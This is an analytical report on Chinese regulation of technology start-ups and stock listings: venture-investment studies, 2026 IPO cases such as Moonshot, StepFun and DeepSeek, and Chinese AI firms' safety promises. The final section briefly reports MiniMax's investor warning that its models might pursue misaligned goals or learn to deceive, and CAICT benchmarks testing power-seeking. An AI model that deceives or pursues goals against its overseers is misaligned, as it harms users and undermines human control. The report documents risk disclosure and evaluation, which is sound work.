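The 22.66% is a relative decline. Investment in the exposed industries fell by only about a tenth, which could be chance, and most of the gap opened because investment in the other industries grew by 35%. Little of that growth can have come from money pulled out of the exposed industries. They lost 0.35 investments a month each, or about 14 in total, which adds only 0.11 to each of the 127 other industries. It seems more likely that money new to Chinese start-ups in 2021 went to industries not close to the platforms. In that case the 22.66% overstates the loss to Chinese start-ups as a whole,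 because some of the money that would have gone to online shopping presumably went to start-ups in other industries.

### How much the guidelines explain

The draft's many checks all point in the same direction, but the size of the effect varies:

| Version of the test (2023 draft) | Investments | New companies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main estimate | −26.7% | −18.7% |
| Without six education industries | −25.3% | −14.5% |
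| Only six months before and after | −33.1% | −18.5% |
| Other industries chosen for similarity to the exposed ones | −28.0% | −16.8% |
| Counting deals instead of investors | −18.3% | |
| New companies from one database only | | −11.5% |

(The draft reads its estimates, which are on a logarithmic scale, directly as percentages. An exact conversion would turn the 26.7% into about 23.5%.)

In July 2021 the government cracked down on private tutoring, an industry in which the platforms had invested heavily. The education row shows that the fall in new companies is more than a fifth smaller when education is left out. The six-month version stops at the end of July 2021, which excludes most of the period after the tutoring rules and the review of Didi, yet it shows a larger fall in investment. Later crackdowns therefore can't account for the whole effect on investment.

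Covid is harder to rule out as an explanation. The method removes shocks that hit all industries equally, but lockdowns affected industries differently. The exposed group includes travel and ride-hailing, which suffered in 2020, and games and online shopping, which gained. If investors rushed into online services during the first year of the pandemic and then lost interest, the result could look much like an effect of the guidelines. Comparing similar industries helps but doesn't rule this out. *The Short-Run Effects of the Cybersecurity Law on Venture Capital Investment* (Liu, Sengstschmid and Dou, 2024) offers a parallel from before the pandemic. It found that venture investment in China fell significantly after the government passed that law in 2016 and began enforcing it in 2017.

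Ant's listing collapsed in November 2020 and the investigation of Alibaba began in December, but investment in the exposed industries did not measurably fall behind the rest until February 2021. The monthly estimates are so rough that a 10% drop in any one month could go undetected. Venture deals also take time to negotiate, so some of the February drop may be a late reaction to Ant. The study can date the break in investment fairly well, but it can't separate the effect of the guidelines from the effects of the two shocks just before them.

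Rong and colleagues attribute the drop to uncertainty about which business models officials would still allow once a start-up grew large. Consistent with that, new companies in the exposed industries became less likely to resemble the big platforms. But a start-up's investors also need a buyer, and the guidelines restricted the most obvious buyers, the big platforms. Tencent cut its stake in JD from 17% to 2.3% in December 2021, and ByteDance closed its strategic investment department the next month. A founder who no longer expected Tencent to buy the company had reason to build something else, even without fearing officials.

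The start-up data are incomplete. Fortune (2024) cited a Financial Times report, based on the start-up database IT Juzi, that the number of companies founded in China had fallen from 51,302 in 2018 to 1,202 in 2023. IT Juzi's chief executive replied that the data did not cover all start-ups. Rong and colleagues combined IT Juzi with a larger database, Jingzhun, and counted 19,196 new companies, compared with 7,484 from IT Juzi alone. With IT Juzi alone, the estimated fall in new companies is the smallest in their table and statistically weak. Databases also tend to list a young company only after it has attracted some attention, so they usually undercount the most recent years. This delay shouldn't affect the comparison much unless it is longer in some industries than in others.

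### Who gained from the campaign

Established competitors seem to have gained from the antitrust cases. The economist Shan Zhao's *Regulating big tech in China* reports a study of share prices around the cases. Alibaba's shares fell about 15% against the market when its investigation began, while those of its rivals JD, Pinduoduo and Vipshop rose. When an investigation ended, the target's shares recovered, and the shares of other platforms with similar practices fell. Investors apparently expected the cases to help competitors, which is the purpose of antitrust law. Comparable cases against American platforms in the United States and the European Union had negligible effects on share prices when they began, probably because those cases take years and their outcomes are less certain.

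Share prices reflect what investors expect, not what merchants or customers get, and they cover only companies that had already listed. A platform the size of JD could take customers from Alibaba immediately, while a founder with an idea first had to find funding.

Both studies leave out small traders. In *Platform economy and missing entrepreneurship*, Pan, Shi and Zhang (2025) examined a state programme that brought e-commerce to the countryside county by county, and found that new business registrations fell by about 4.6% in the counties it reached. If the growth of platforms can crowd out local businesses, restraining platforms might bring some of them back, but a database of start-ups that seek venture capital would not record that recovery. One year is also a short time to judge a competition policy.

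### Companies that lost their political connections

Staying on good terms with officials is an obvious defence against a listing veto, but research on political connections suggests that it has a drawback. Simply comparing connected and unconnected companies wouldn't show this, since successful companies attract officials. Zhong and Zheng (2025), in *Do political connections stifle firm innovation?* (Strategic Management Journal), instead used China's anti-corruption campaigns between 1999 and 2015. When the Party unexpectedly removed a senior official, companies with ties to that official lost their connection for reasons that had little to do with their research. The study compares the change in these companies' patenting with the change at companies that lost no connection.

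The companies that lost a connection filed significantly more patent applications. The increase was larger in competitive markets and among companies that already had extensive technical knowledge. Presumably, a company that can no longer count on favours has to compete with better products, which is more urgent in a competitive market and easier with existing technical knowledge.

An anti-corruption campaign, however, not only cuts political ties but may also free companies from paying bribes, or frighten managers into looking busy with approved activities. Cheng and Li (2023), in *Political Connections, Competition, and Innovation*, avoid this problem by studying the sudden deaths of politically connected directors. Many Chinese companies appoint retired officials as independent directors, and when one died unexpectedly, the company's patent applications rose by 34%, or 14 patents. The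 increase was larger when the director had held a higher rank. Since a death changes nothing else in the company's surroundings, this design isolates the effect of political ties better than studying a campaign does, and the two results agree. Zhang and Zhong (2025), in *Do anti-corruption efforts improve corporate innovation?*, also found more invention patent applications in areas with intense anti-corruption efforts, though those areas may differ in other ways.

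The patent evidence is again the weak point. Zhong and Zheng found more applications but not necessarily more grants, so some of the extra filings may have been poor. Applying for patents can also show officials that a company serves the national push for technology, and a company that has just lost its patron has reason to do that. Cong and Howell's delayed companies lost grants and citations as well as applications, so the evidence that freezes harm research is firmer than the evidence that losing connections helps it. The studies of connections observe only companies that lost them, so they do not show that a company which builds connections to protect a listing will invent less.

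### Speech, donations and disclosure

Nobody seems to have measured whether control over listings makes executives keep quiet. The nearest evidence is in *The Party and the Firm*, which measures how closely Chinese companies' public language follows the Communist Party's. Such language is common but not universal, has spread over time, and is strongest among state-owned companies and in strategic industries. Companies used more of it after regulators inspected them. Share prices of companies that used it also fell further than others' after events that damaged the Party's reputation, so investors seem to think the language reflects real ties.

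*Firms' Rhetorical Nationalism* finds a similar trend in over 41,000 annual reports from 2000 to 2020, using machine learning to build lists of words for national pride, hostility to foreigners and related themes. A 20-year trend could have many causes, whereas the change after inspections links a company's language to a particular contact with the state. Both methods count what companies say, so they can't detect when a founder stops criticising regulators, as Ma did after October 2020.

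Donations are easier to observe, but it is still hard to tell why companies make them. *Getting Back a Level Playing Field under State Capitalism* (Du, Lu and colleagues, 2019) examines gifts to the government's relief campaign after the 2008 Wenchuan earthquake. Share prices rose for donors not controlled by the state. The researchers attribute this to the better treatment these companies could then expect from officials. Investors may also have read a large gift as a sign that the company had cash to spare.

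A small group of prominent companies made the common prosperity pledges of 2021. Tencent committed its first 50 billion yuan that April, the same month Alibaba was fined and four months before Xi made the slogan a priority, according to TechNode's *Why Chinese tech giants are becoming very generous* (2021). Bloomberg checked 4,000 companies and found that only about 2%, or about 80, had mentioned common prosperity, as reported in Asia Business Daily's *Xi Jinping's 'Common Prosperity' Sees Massive Participation from Chinese Companies*. Those 80 included some of the most influential companies in China. If fear drove the pledges, it was mostly among companies large enough to be the next target.

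Rules attached to a listing can change companies' behaviour without any threat. *Does Disclosure Mandate Affect Firms Contribution to Poverty Alleviation* studies a requirement that companies listed on the mainland report what they do to reduce poverty. It compares them with companies that operated on the mainland but were listed only in Hong Kong, which did not have to report. Companies required to report took part in significantly more poverty relief. The effect was strongest among small companies and those without political connections, which had previously faced less pressure to help.

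The CSRC has also offered companies faster listings in return for serving a political goal. *Securities Regulator Seeks to Favor Impoverished Counties* (Wang, 2016) reports that in September 2016 the CSRC, which had called poverty relief a "noble political duty", let companies in officially poor counties skip the IPO queue. By 14 December, 24 companies had announced plans to move their registered addresses to poor areas, according to Shanghai Daily. The CSRC complained of "regulatory arbitrage", because a company could change its address without bringing the county any jobs.

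Luoyang Aojite Mushroom, one of the companies that moved, had faced a queue of about 600. It relocated within Henan province to Lankao, a county well known for its long fight against poverty. Caixin Global's *Poverty-Alleviation Policy Backfires on Company* (2017) reports that in January 2017 the province proposed removing Lankao from the list of poor counties.

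## Chinese AI companies seeking to list in 2026

Chinese AI companies' access to the stock market widened and then narrowed over about six months in 2026. In June the CSRC's chairman promised to make listing easier for companies that build AI models. By early December, regulators had reportedly held back robot makers, told banks to pause mainland IPOs and barred young companies with foreign parents from listing outside the mainland. Two AI companies with ties to the Shanghai government had suspended their listing plans.

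### From June's promise to November's pause

On 17 June 2026 Wu Qing, the CSRC's chairman, told a finance conference in Shanghai that the STAR board would open its "fifth listing standard" to AI companies. According to Global Times' *China's top securities regulator to expand support for IPOs in AI field* (2026), the standard suits companies that have yet to make a profit. They are judged on market value and research instead, and need a state-approved product with a large market and some results to show. A lab that loses money could then raise funds at home, which the old merit system had ruled out. Officials would still have a say in who qualifies, because the product needs state approval.

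Several technology companies had already moved quickly toward listing. Unitree, which makes humanoid and four-legged robots, passed the Shanghai exchange's listing committee in 73 days, one of the year's fastest reviews. Caixin reported that on 9 July the CSRC registered Enflame, an AI chip designer whose largest customer, Tencent, owns more than 20% of the company. The memory chip maker ChangXin raised $8 billion and was due to start trading in Shanghai on 27 July, according to Fortune (2026).

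Unitree opened its offering to subscribers on 10 August at 150.8 yuan a share, according to Caixin's *T早报｜宇树科技今日开启申购；OpenAI暂停新模型Astra部分研发工作；摩尔线程拟赴港上市* (2026). The shares rose more than fivefold on their debut. By 21 September they had fallen 55% from their peak, which still left people who had bought in the offering with at least

5 × (1 − 0.55) = 2.25

times their money. Those who bought at the top had lost more than half of theirs.

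That month the CSRC reportedly used informal guidance to hold back listings by makers of humanoid robots. The Information's *China Curbs Humanoid IPOs After Unitree’s Volatile Debut* reported this first. Reuters then spoke to its own unnamed sources, who disagreed about how far the guidance went. In the Reuters story, carried in AsiaOne's *China slows humanoid robot IPO rush as hype outruns reality* (2026), one person said that humanoid listings had effectively frozen, while another said there was no formal ban, only a slowdown. At least half a dozen companies were preparing to list.

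Regulators also doubted the robot makers' revenue. Some companies earned much of it from centres where robots collect training data, and from joint ventures in which local governments could put up 80% to 90% of the initial funding. One person close to investors estimated that some valuations would fall by 60% to 70% without revenue from the data-collection centres. Local governments had funded orders that helped companies meet the listing thresholds, but the national regulator hesitated to count that revenue.

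On this evidence the brake was mostly investor protection. Nobody has suggested that the robot makers had offended anyone, and Beijing still treats their technology as a national priority. Nor was the whole market shut. Mainland companies had raised $148.9 billion from share sales and convertible securities so far that year, 59% more than in the same period of 2025, and technology companies accounted for about

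0.41 × $148.9bn ≈ $61bn.

But a robot maker waiting to list had no published test to meet and no date to plan around.

The pause that the CSRC reportedly asked banks for in early November covered mainland IPOs in general, and the order against young red-chip companies followed later that month. Officials announced the openings in public, while the restrictions became known through leaks:

| 2026 | What happened | How it became known |
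| --- | --- | --- |
| 17 June | The CSRC promises an easier route for AI model companies | Public speech |
| 9 July | The CSRC registers Enflame | CSRC website |
| September | The CSRC holds back humanoid-robot listings | Unnamed sources |
| Early November | The CSRC tells banks to pause mainland IPOs | Unnamed sources |
| 21 November | The CSRC has told law firms it won't approve young red-chip listings | Press report |
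| Late November | StepFun and Infinigence suspend their Hong Kong plans | Two unnamed people |

### StepFun and the Shanghai Party chief

StepFun, a Shanghai developer of AI models, had done most of what regulators seemed to want. Its backers included state-linked funds, Shanghai investors, a fund of the insurer China Life, and Tencent. On 3 April it turned its Shanghai entity into a joint-stock company, the form a mainland company needs to sell shares directly in Hong Kong. It hoped to list by the end of the year. By May it was about to close a $2.5 billion funding round that included the Hong Kong government's investment company.

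On 24 November China's anti-corruption watchdog announced an investigation of Chen Jining, the Party chief of Shanghai and a member of the Politburo. Chen had made AI central to the city's economic plans and promoted start-ups by graduates of Tsinghua University, which he once ran. *Chinese AI Firms Halt Hong Kong IPO Plans* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a Reuters report of 4 December in which two unnamed people said that StepFun had put its listing on hold soon after the investigation became public, and that Infinigence, a seller of computing capacity to AI developers, had done the same. Both companies had received support from a Shanghai state investment company.

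Two people also said that the CSRC was reviewing technology investments linked to Chen, including those of a $2.2 billion city fund. Reuters found no wrongdoing by the two companies it named, and neither they nor the CSRC answered its questions. It is unclear whether an official told the companies to stop or they expected their applications to stall. Not all Shanghai technology companies are affected, and some delays may ease once the city has a new Party chief.

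None of the five published grounds for barring an overseas listing covers a company whose patron is under investigation. In the earlier studies, companies that lost a patron filed more patents, but StepFun has for now lost a source of money.

### Why Moonshot is closing its Cayman parent

Moonshot AI, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, is a fuller example of what a company will change to get a listing. Yang Zhilin, who had studied at Carnegie Mellon University, co-founded it in 2023. It raised some of its early money from dollar funds, through a Cayman parent that controlled the Chinese business by contract. Its investors include Alibaba, Tencent, IDG Capital and HSG, formerly the Chinese arm of the American firm Sequoia.

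On 31 December 2025 Yang wrote that Moonshot had raised $500 million and held more than 10 billion yuan (about $1.4 billion) in cash, and Caixin Global (2026) reported that the company did not plan to list soon. Eight months later it filed confidentially to list in Hong Kong.

Moonshot needed money sooner than Yang's message suggested. By June it had started its third financing in six months (Bloomberg, *China’s Moonshot AI Seeks $30 Billion Value in New Funding Talks*, 2026). In July it released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that anyone can download, and asked its shareholders to approve a listing. People familiar with the matter, quoted in *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026), put its annualised revenue at $300 million in June, up from $200 million in April. Demand for K3 then strained its computing capacity. In September it was considering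 a second listing in Shanghai. *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing* (Ruberry, 2026) attributes this to its need for cash and the number of companies waiting to list in Hong Kong.

Moonshot needed the CSRC's clearance to list in Hong Kong. The 2023 filing rules allow offshore holding structures, but by April, companies that wanted to keep one had to prove to the CSRC that they needed it (Caixin Global, 2026). Moonshot had not yet decided whether to keep its structure. It later told shareholders that it would dismantle it, after Beijing made clear that an exemption was unlikely, according to The Next Web's *$20bn Kimi developer Moonshot abandons VIE structure for HK listing*, which draws on a South China Morning Post report based on unnamed sources. The Information's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO* also attributes the overhaul to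 a change in the regulators' position.

State investment gave Moonshot another reason to drop its offshore parent. In May it raised more than $2 billion from investors that included the state-owned carrier China Mobile, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). State shareholders make an offshore parent harder to keep, as Caixin Global explains in StepFun's case. A state investor needs approval to put money abroad and must follow special procedures for state assets. Regulators also ask why a company that raises most of its money at home needs a foreign parent.

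Pressure from regulators still seems to be the main reason Moonshot began dismantling its offshore structure. The company had attracted its first investors through that structure, and dismantling it is slow and expensive. Without the pressure, Moonshot would probably not have started while it was short of cash and raising a new round every two months.

### How the investors move onshore

The Wall Street Journal described the process on 13 November, citing people familiar with it. ifeng's *Kimi估值500亿美元，月之暗面为什么急着拆掉海外架构？* (2026) sets out the steps. Moonshot winds down the Cayman company and buys back early investors' shares in it. The investors then use the money to buy shares in Moonshot's main company in mainland China. They may keep the option of trading in dollars through an entity outside the mainland.

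Moonshot has not published the price of the buyback. Suppose that a fund owns 1% of the Cayman company (an invented figure), and that Moonshot pays the valuation from its October round, about $50 billion according to the research firm Sacra. Moonshot pays the fund

0.01 × $50bn = $500m,

and the fund returns $500 million for 1% of the mainland company. Its share of the business is the same as before. But it has now sold its old shares at a large profit on paper, and may owe tax on that profit before the listing has earned it any cash.

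Delay made the exchange more expensive. In spring, when investors valued Moonshot at $20 billion, the same 1% would have cost $200 million. If foreign funds own 30% (another invented figure), the exchange would now involve $15 billion, three times the largest figure reported for the listing. Moonshot could not pay that at once from its own cash, so it presumably exchanges the stakes in stages or at a lower price. Each investor also has to agree, and they invested at different times, in different currencies and on different terms.

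### What happens to foreign influence

Foreign funds had only a contractual claim on the company that builds Kimi, like the claim Didi's shareholders have on Didi's licensed firms. After the restructuring, they will own part of the operating company, which is a firmer claim in that respect.

In other respects they lose leverage. The old structure let them negotiate special rights under Cayman law and sell shares to one another without moving money through China. Chinese law will now govern their rights, and they will presumably have to register transfers and convert currency in China, unless the dollar option survives.

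The change also removes a barrier between the company and the state. ByteDance sold the state 1% of a Chinese subsidiary but no stake in its global parent. Moonshot will have no separate parent, so state-owned China Mobile will hold shares in the same company as Moonshot's other investors.

There is no public sign that foreign investors ever steered what Moonshot builds, so they may be losing influence that they never used. Moonshot isn't cutting its foreign ties either. It hired Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank for the listing, alongside the Chinese bank CICC, and it has held talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google about hosting Kimi in return for a share of the revenue. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot's $5bn Hong Kong IPO and the gap in export controls*, points out that American export controls restrict chips but not capital. (A separate US Treasury rule has limited American private investment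 in advanced Chinese AI since January 2025, so Beijing is not the only government pushing dollar funds away.)

### Manus and the veto over a sale

Selling the whole company is the other common way for founders and investors to get their money out, and Beijing has shown it can block that too. Manus, which makes AI agents, started in China and moved its base to Singapore in 2025. That December, Meta announced it would buy the company, but Chinese authorities blocked the purchase in spring 2026 after a security review of foreign investment. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) calls it China's first such block in AI.

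Foreign investors in companies like Manus often ask for clauses that protect them from American restrictions. One kind requires key staff to move abroad and the Chinese business to wind down. Morgan Lewis warns that this conflicts directly with what China's security review protects. Another kind obliges the company to buy back the investors' shares if a regulator acts against it. The law firm warns that this encourages hasty restructuring, which may itself attract regulators' attention.

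The Manus block showed that Chinese officials could reach a company based in Singapore, so a Cayman parent would probably not have protected Moonshot for long either. Moonshot's return onshore therefore looks less decisive, though it means officials do not have to argue that they have jurisdiction.

China's planning agency and other regulators also told several private companies to refuse American investment unless they had official approval, according to the Taiwanese finance site 鉅亨網, which was summarising a Bloomberg report of 24 April based on unnamed sources. The guidance was partly a response to the Manus deal. A founder who can neither sell to an American company nor take American money has more to lose if the CSRC blocks a listing, because the alternatives are worse.

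### The claim of proactive alignment

Companies in these cases changed after officials objected, or stopped when a patron lost power. The proactive alignment that Nye and Sun describe is harder to see because no order or objection comes first. They expect it most among the new AI companies, which they call "policy-native" because these companies supposedly built their funding, hardware and products around state priorities from the start. They conclude that the companies now aim primarily for alignment and that profit follows from it.

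They attribute this to the state's control of resources. China runs national computing projects and gives vouchers for computing time to start-ups that work on favoured topics. In March 2025 Shenzhen gave nearly 200 million yuan in such vouchers to more than 40 companies. Shanghai followed with 6 billion yuan for computing, 3 billion for models and 1 billion for data.

The sums are small for the largest labs. Shenzhen's vouchers came to less than

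200m ÷ 40 = 5m yuan

per company on average, while Moonshot held 10 billion yuan in cash at the end of 2025. Vouchers may well shape what a small start-up works on, but Moonshot or DeepSeek would hardly rearrange the whole company for them. Permission to list, contracts from state customers and investment by state companies involve far more money.

### DeepSeek's independence from outside capital

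DeepSeek is Nye and Sun's leading example. High-Flyer, the hedge fund of DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, funded the company until 2026. High-Flyer spent 200 million yuan on computing in 2019 and another billion in 2021, and acquired roughly 10,000 advanced chips before the United States restricted their sale. Nye and Sun argue that this funding, which included no foreign venture capital, matched Beijing's wish for AI under Chinese control.

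They also see a political motive in the timing of High-Flyer's move into artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual work. By 2021 High-Flyer managed more than 100 billion yuan, and both the public and regulators were turning against algorithmic trading. In April 2023 it announced that it would concentrate on AGI, and ten months later the exchanges punished a rival fund. High-Flyer may have moved from an unpopular industry into a favoured one to protect itself, but it made its first big chip purchase in 2019, when AI was already useful for trading.

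Liang's own ambition explains at least as much. *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that Liang repeated the goal of AGI to investors in May 2026. By then, DeepSeek no longer needed a story to distance itself from trading. A founder who wants to do years of research without pressure to sell products has good reason to avoid outside investors, whatever the government prefers.

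DeepSeek still had no outside investors when Nye and Sun published their article on 20 March 2026. By June it was raising its first large round, with Tencent and the battery maker CATL as key investors, and Liang led the round to keep control. A second round of nearly $16 billion then brought in powerful state-backed institutions, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. The vehicle for the second round owns 17.3% of DeepSeek, valuing the company at about 615.5 billion yuan ($91.7 billion), according to registration records reported on 20 November in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*.

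China Mobile supplied about 7.7% of that round, which gives it

0.077 × 17.3% ≈ 1.3%

of DeepSeek. An entity under the broker Citic Securities contributed about the same, and China Telecom, also state-owned, took part as well. China Mobile's stake is a little larger than the 1% that the state bought in ByteDance's Chinese unit, though no special rights attached to it have become public.

DeepSeek's second funding round was about twice the size of ChangXin's IPO, so a Chinese lab in high demand can raise as much money without listing as it could through an IPO. The CSRC's power to block a listing therefore gives it less control over such a lab. However, some of the money raised this way belongs to the state, and the investors will presumably want to sell their shares one day, most easily on a stock exchange.

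The investors Yicai names are Chinese companies and funds that operate in China, as Nye and Sun's account would predict. But Beijing's guidance against American capital and the US Treasury's limits on American investors would have led to much the same list, regardless of Liang's views on state priorities.

### Chips, customers and open models

Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, is the second case. It trained its image model GLM-Image entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips and then, according to Nye and Sun, trained the larger GLM-5 on 100,000 of them. But the US Department of Commerce had put Zhipu on its Entity List in January 2025, so American suppliers need a licence to sell to it. Nye and Sun accept that sanctions forced the first step, but argue that Zhipu went further than it had to by writing software tuned to Huawei's design and making its models work with other Chinese chips too.

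A company that expects to stay under American sanction for years would do all of that in its own interest. Nye and Sun also say that Zhipu's domestic peers favoured tools that depend on Nvidia. Those peers answered to the same Chinese government, so Beijing's wishes alone cannot explain why Zhipu moved away from Nvidia and they did not, and the American sanction is a better explanation.

Of the choices Nye and Sun list, DeepSeek's treatment of chip makers is the hardest to explain without the government. DeepSeek gave early access to its V4 model to Huawei and the Chinese chip designer Cambricon, but not to American manufacturers, according to a Financial Times report they cite. Helping Huawei makes commercial sense because many Chinese customers cannot buy Nvidia's best chips. But giving Nvidia the same access would have taken little effort and helped DeepSeek's users abroad.

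They also count DeepSeek's decision to release models under a very permissive licence as anticipating government policy, because Beijing announced support for open-source AI in March 2026, well after DeepSeek had begun. But the government may as easily have copied a strategy that had already worked. Meta, which did not need Beijing's approval to list its shares, had been releasing models for download in the United States since 2023. If every match between a company's choice and a later policy counts as anticipation, almost nothing a successful company does could be evidence against the theory.

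State customers are a third explanation. Nye and Sun attribute much of the demand for Alibaba's AI servers to public bodies and state-affiliated companies, and the robot makers' revenue from local governments was large enough to worry the CSRC. A company that builds what these customers order follows state priorities while pursuing its own sales. This gives the state real influence, but the companies are responding to orders rather than guessing what officials want. Nye and Sun also cite executives whose proposals to the legislature, such as standards for humanoid robots, matched the state's list of priorities, but companies in other countries also lobby for standards in their own industries.

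### Companies that do not fit

Moonshot is the clearest exception to the policy-native pattern. Although it was founded after the crackdown, as the theory requires, it took dollar funding through the Cayman Islands and ruled out a quick listing. It began to dismantle its Cayman structure only when regulators made clear that it would otherwise struggle to list. Nye and Sun associate such late adjustment with the older platforms. Zhipu, one of their two main examples of the new generation, doesn't fit the theory's timing either, because it was founded in 2019, before the crackdown began.

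Their theory also holds that alignment protects a company from becoming a political liability. The humanoid-robot makers had entered one of Beijing's most favoured industries and sold to local governments, but the CSRC still held them back. StepFun had state shareholders and had begun to give up its offshore structure, but it still suspended its listing within days of the investigation of Chen.

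## Safety promises by Chinese AI companies

Moonshot is dismantling its offshore parent to get a listing, and DeepSeek has taken money from state-owned investors. China's leading AI developers have also made public promises about safety. An industry alliance guided by a government ministry organised the most widely signed of these, and the government also decides which companies may list. The promises may therefore reflect officials' concerns more than what the companies would have promised on their own.

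### Two sets of promises

In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments obtained safety commitments from 16 AI companies at a summit in Seoul. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign, although the organisers had approached others. Signatories agreed to publish a framework explaining how they assess risks and when they might hold a model back. They also promised not to develop or deploy a system if they could not reduce its risks enough (Computer Weekly, *AI Seoul Summit*). MiniMax, which makes language and video models and chat apps, joined in February 2025, as did 01.AI, another Chinese developer (MLex, 2025).

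China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which the industry ministry guides, launched its own version in December 2024. The first 17 signatories included Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, ByteDance's cloud business, Ant and DeepSeek. All three Chinese companies on the Seoul list also signed, as did China Mobile and an AI subsidiary of China Telecom. Moonshot and StepFun were not among the 17. In the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), the companies promised to:

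- put a named leader and a team in charge of safety, and define "safety risk baselines";
- test models before each release or update, using red teams (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses);
- protect training data and users' data;
- monitor and test the security of the systems that run the models;
- tell the public what a model can do, where it fails and what risks it carries;
- research the risks of new applications such as AI agents and robots.

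Some of the wording matches the Seoul text, but the Chinese signatories did not promise to hold back a model that is too dangerous. Singer suggests that such a promise may have looked too restrictive while the government was trying to show that it welcomed AI after its damaging crackdown on technology companies.

### What outsiders can check

The alliance's text contains no deadlines, audits or penalties. An outsider can check whether a company has published something about its safety work, but not whether its red team was thorough. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found in 2025 that none of the Chinese companies on the Seoul list had fulfilled the Seoul commitments, and that DeepSeek was missing from a second round of the Chinese commitments.

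Worldwide, 12 companies published frontier safety frameworks in 2025, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Second key update* (2025). The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI companies, lists five companies with fuller frameworks, none of them Chinese: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The institute also considers these frameworks weak, and notes that the companies published them as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025) reported that Zhipu had shared somewhat more information than in the previous edition.

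Chinese companies can also submit their models for safety assessment by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. ChinAI, a newsletter on Chinese AI, reports that CAICT invited companies to register for its 2026 assessments, which lead to certificates and published results. Because companies choose whether to enter, the results probably make the industry look safer than it is.

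### What the law requires

Rules issued in July 2023 require developers to register any chatbot or image generator they offer to the public. *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing-based safety organisation Concordia AI, reports 238 registrations in 2024, bringing the total to 302 by the end of that year. It compares the process to a licensing system, with tests for content, discrimination and other domestic concerns.

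Further checks also depend on public influence. Zhipu told investors that a provider must file its algorithm and apply for a security assessment if its service has "public opinion attributes or the capacity for social mobilization". This clearly covers a popular chatbot, but probably not a more capable model that a company uses only in its own laboratory, even if that model could help someone write malware.

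Chinese law now regulates more than content. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that in April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other bodies ordered companies, universities and research institutes to set up ethics committees to review AI projects in advance. Because the law requires this, a company's compliance is weak evidence of what it would do voluntarily.

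### What Zhipu and MiniMax told investors

Zhipu began trading in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, the first major Chinese generative AI start-up to go public, according to China Daily (2026). MiniMax listed the next day, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Both companies had to describe their risks to investors before listing.

MiniMax warned directly about loss of control, meaning AI that acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it. It said its models might "pursue goals misaligned with user or societal interests", that advanced systems could develop an unexpected ability to deceive, and that competition could make these risks worse. Elsewhere it listed the risks of fraud, fake news, cyberattacks, self-harm and emotional dependence, particularly among minors. It also said that Chinese rules forbid content that is obscene, superstitious or harmful to national dignity,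 and admitted that it could not promise to catch all of it.

Such warnings help protect a company from lawsuits by disappointed shareholders, so they are weak evidence of how carefully MiniMax trains its models. But MiniMax raised loss of control even though it needed the CSRC's clearance to list in Hong Kong, which suggests the subject is not taboo.

Zhipu's warnings about flawed models focus on inaccurate, biased or unfair output, which could drive customers away. The company said it could not be sure that officials would always consider its compliance measures sufficient. It did not have to apply for a cybersecurity review before listing, but it warned that officials could open one if they decided that its products might affect national security, and that the rules did not specify how they would decide this.

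Zhipu planned to spend about 70% of the proceeds on research into general-purpose models and to split the rest equally between its model platform, partnerships and investments, and general expenses. It allocated no share specifically to safety, though some of the model research may serve that purpose. In its annual results announcement in March, Zhipu called raising the upper limit of intelligence "the only physical first principle of this era".

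The listing did lead to one new publication. Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Environmental, Social and Governance Report* (2026), Zhipu's first under its registered name, includes a part on the ethics of science and technology. A published Hong Kong exchange rule requires such reports from all listed companies, so this one did not result from the CSRC's discretion.

MiniMax's documents also describe how the company changed a product after losing access to a market, though the Chinese government wasn't involved. In December 2024 Apple removed an older version of MiniMax's chat app Talkie from its App Store in some countries, and average daily downloads fell by about 16,800. MiniMax adjusted the app's features to improve its risk management, among other things, and an updated version was available from mid-February 2025. Apple gave no reason for the removal, so MiniMax had to guess which changes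 would satisfy it, much as an applicant facing a listing veto does.

### Which risks get attention

The compulsory rules and the voluntary promises cover different risks:

| Risk | Compulsory registration | The 17 companies' promises |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forbidden content | A main subject of the tests | Not mentioned |
| Social stability | Influence on public opinion triggers extra checks | Not mentioned |
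| Misuse, such as cyberattacks or weapons | Not among the main subjects of the tests | Not named; general red-teaming only |
| Loss of control | Not among the main subjects of the tests | "Uncontrollable elements" named once, as a research topic |

The companies presumably saw no need to promise censorship that the law already required. Singer describes the red-teaming as a search for severe threats, but the text of the promise gives priority to a model's understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and to its performance in fields such as education, health care and finance. A company could keep that promise without testing whether its model can help build a weapon.

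State bodies have changed their views on the risk of losing control of AI. CAICT's first safety benchmark, in April 2024, included tests for "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity". By May 2025, according to ChinAI, an update reported only on hallucination, a model's tendency to make things up. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank later ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it considered the danger unlikely in the near term. The think tank also found that most coding models lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

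Attention widened again in February 2026, when CAICT released a second version of its benchmark that covers frontier risks, the dangers specific to the most capable models (Concordia AI, *AI Safety in China #26*). By September, China's AI regulator was warning about loss of control and about AI in biology, according to Concordia AI.

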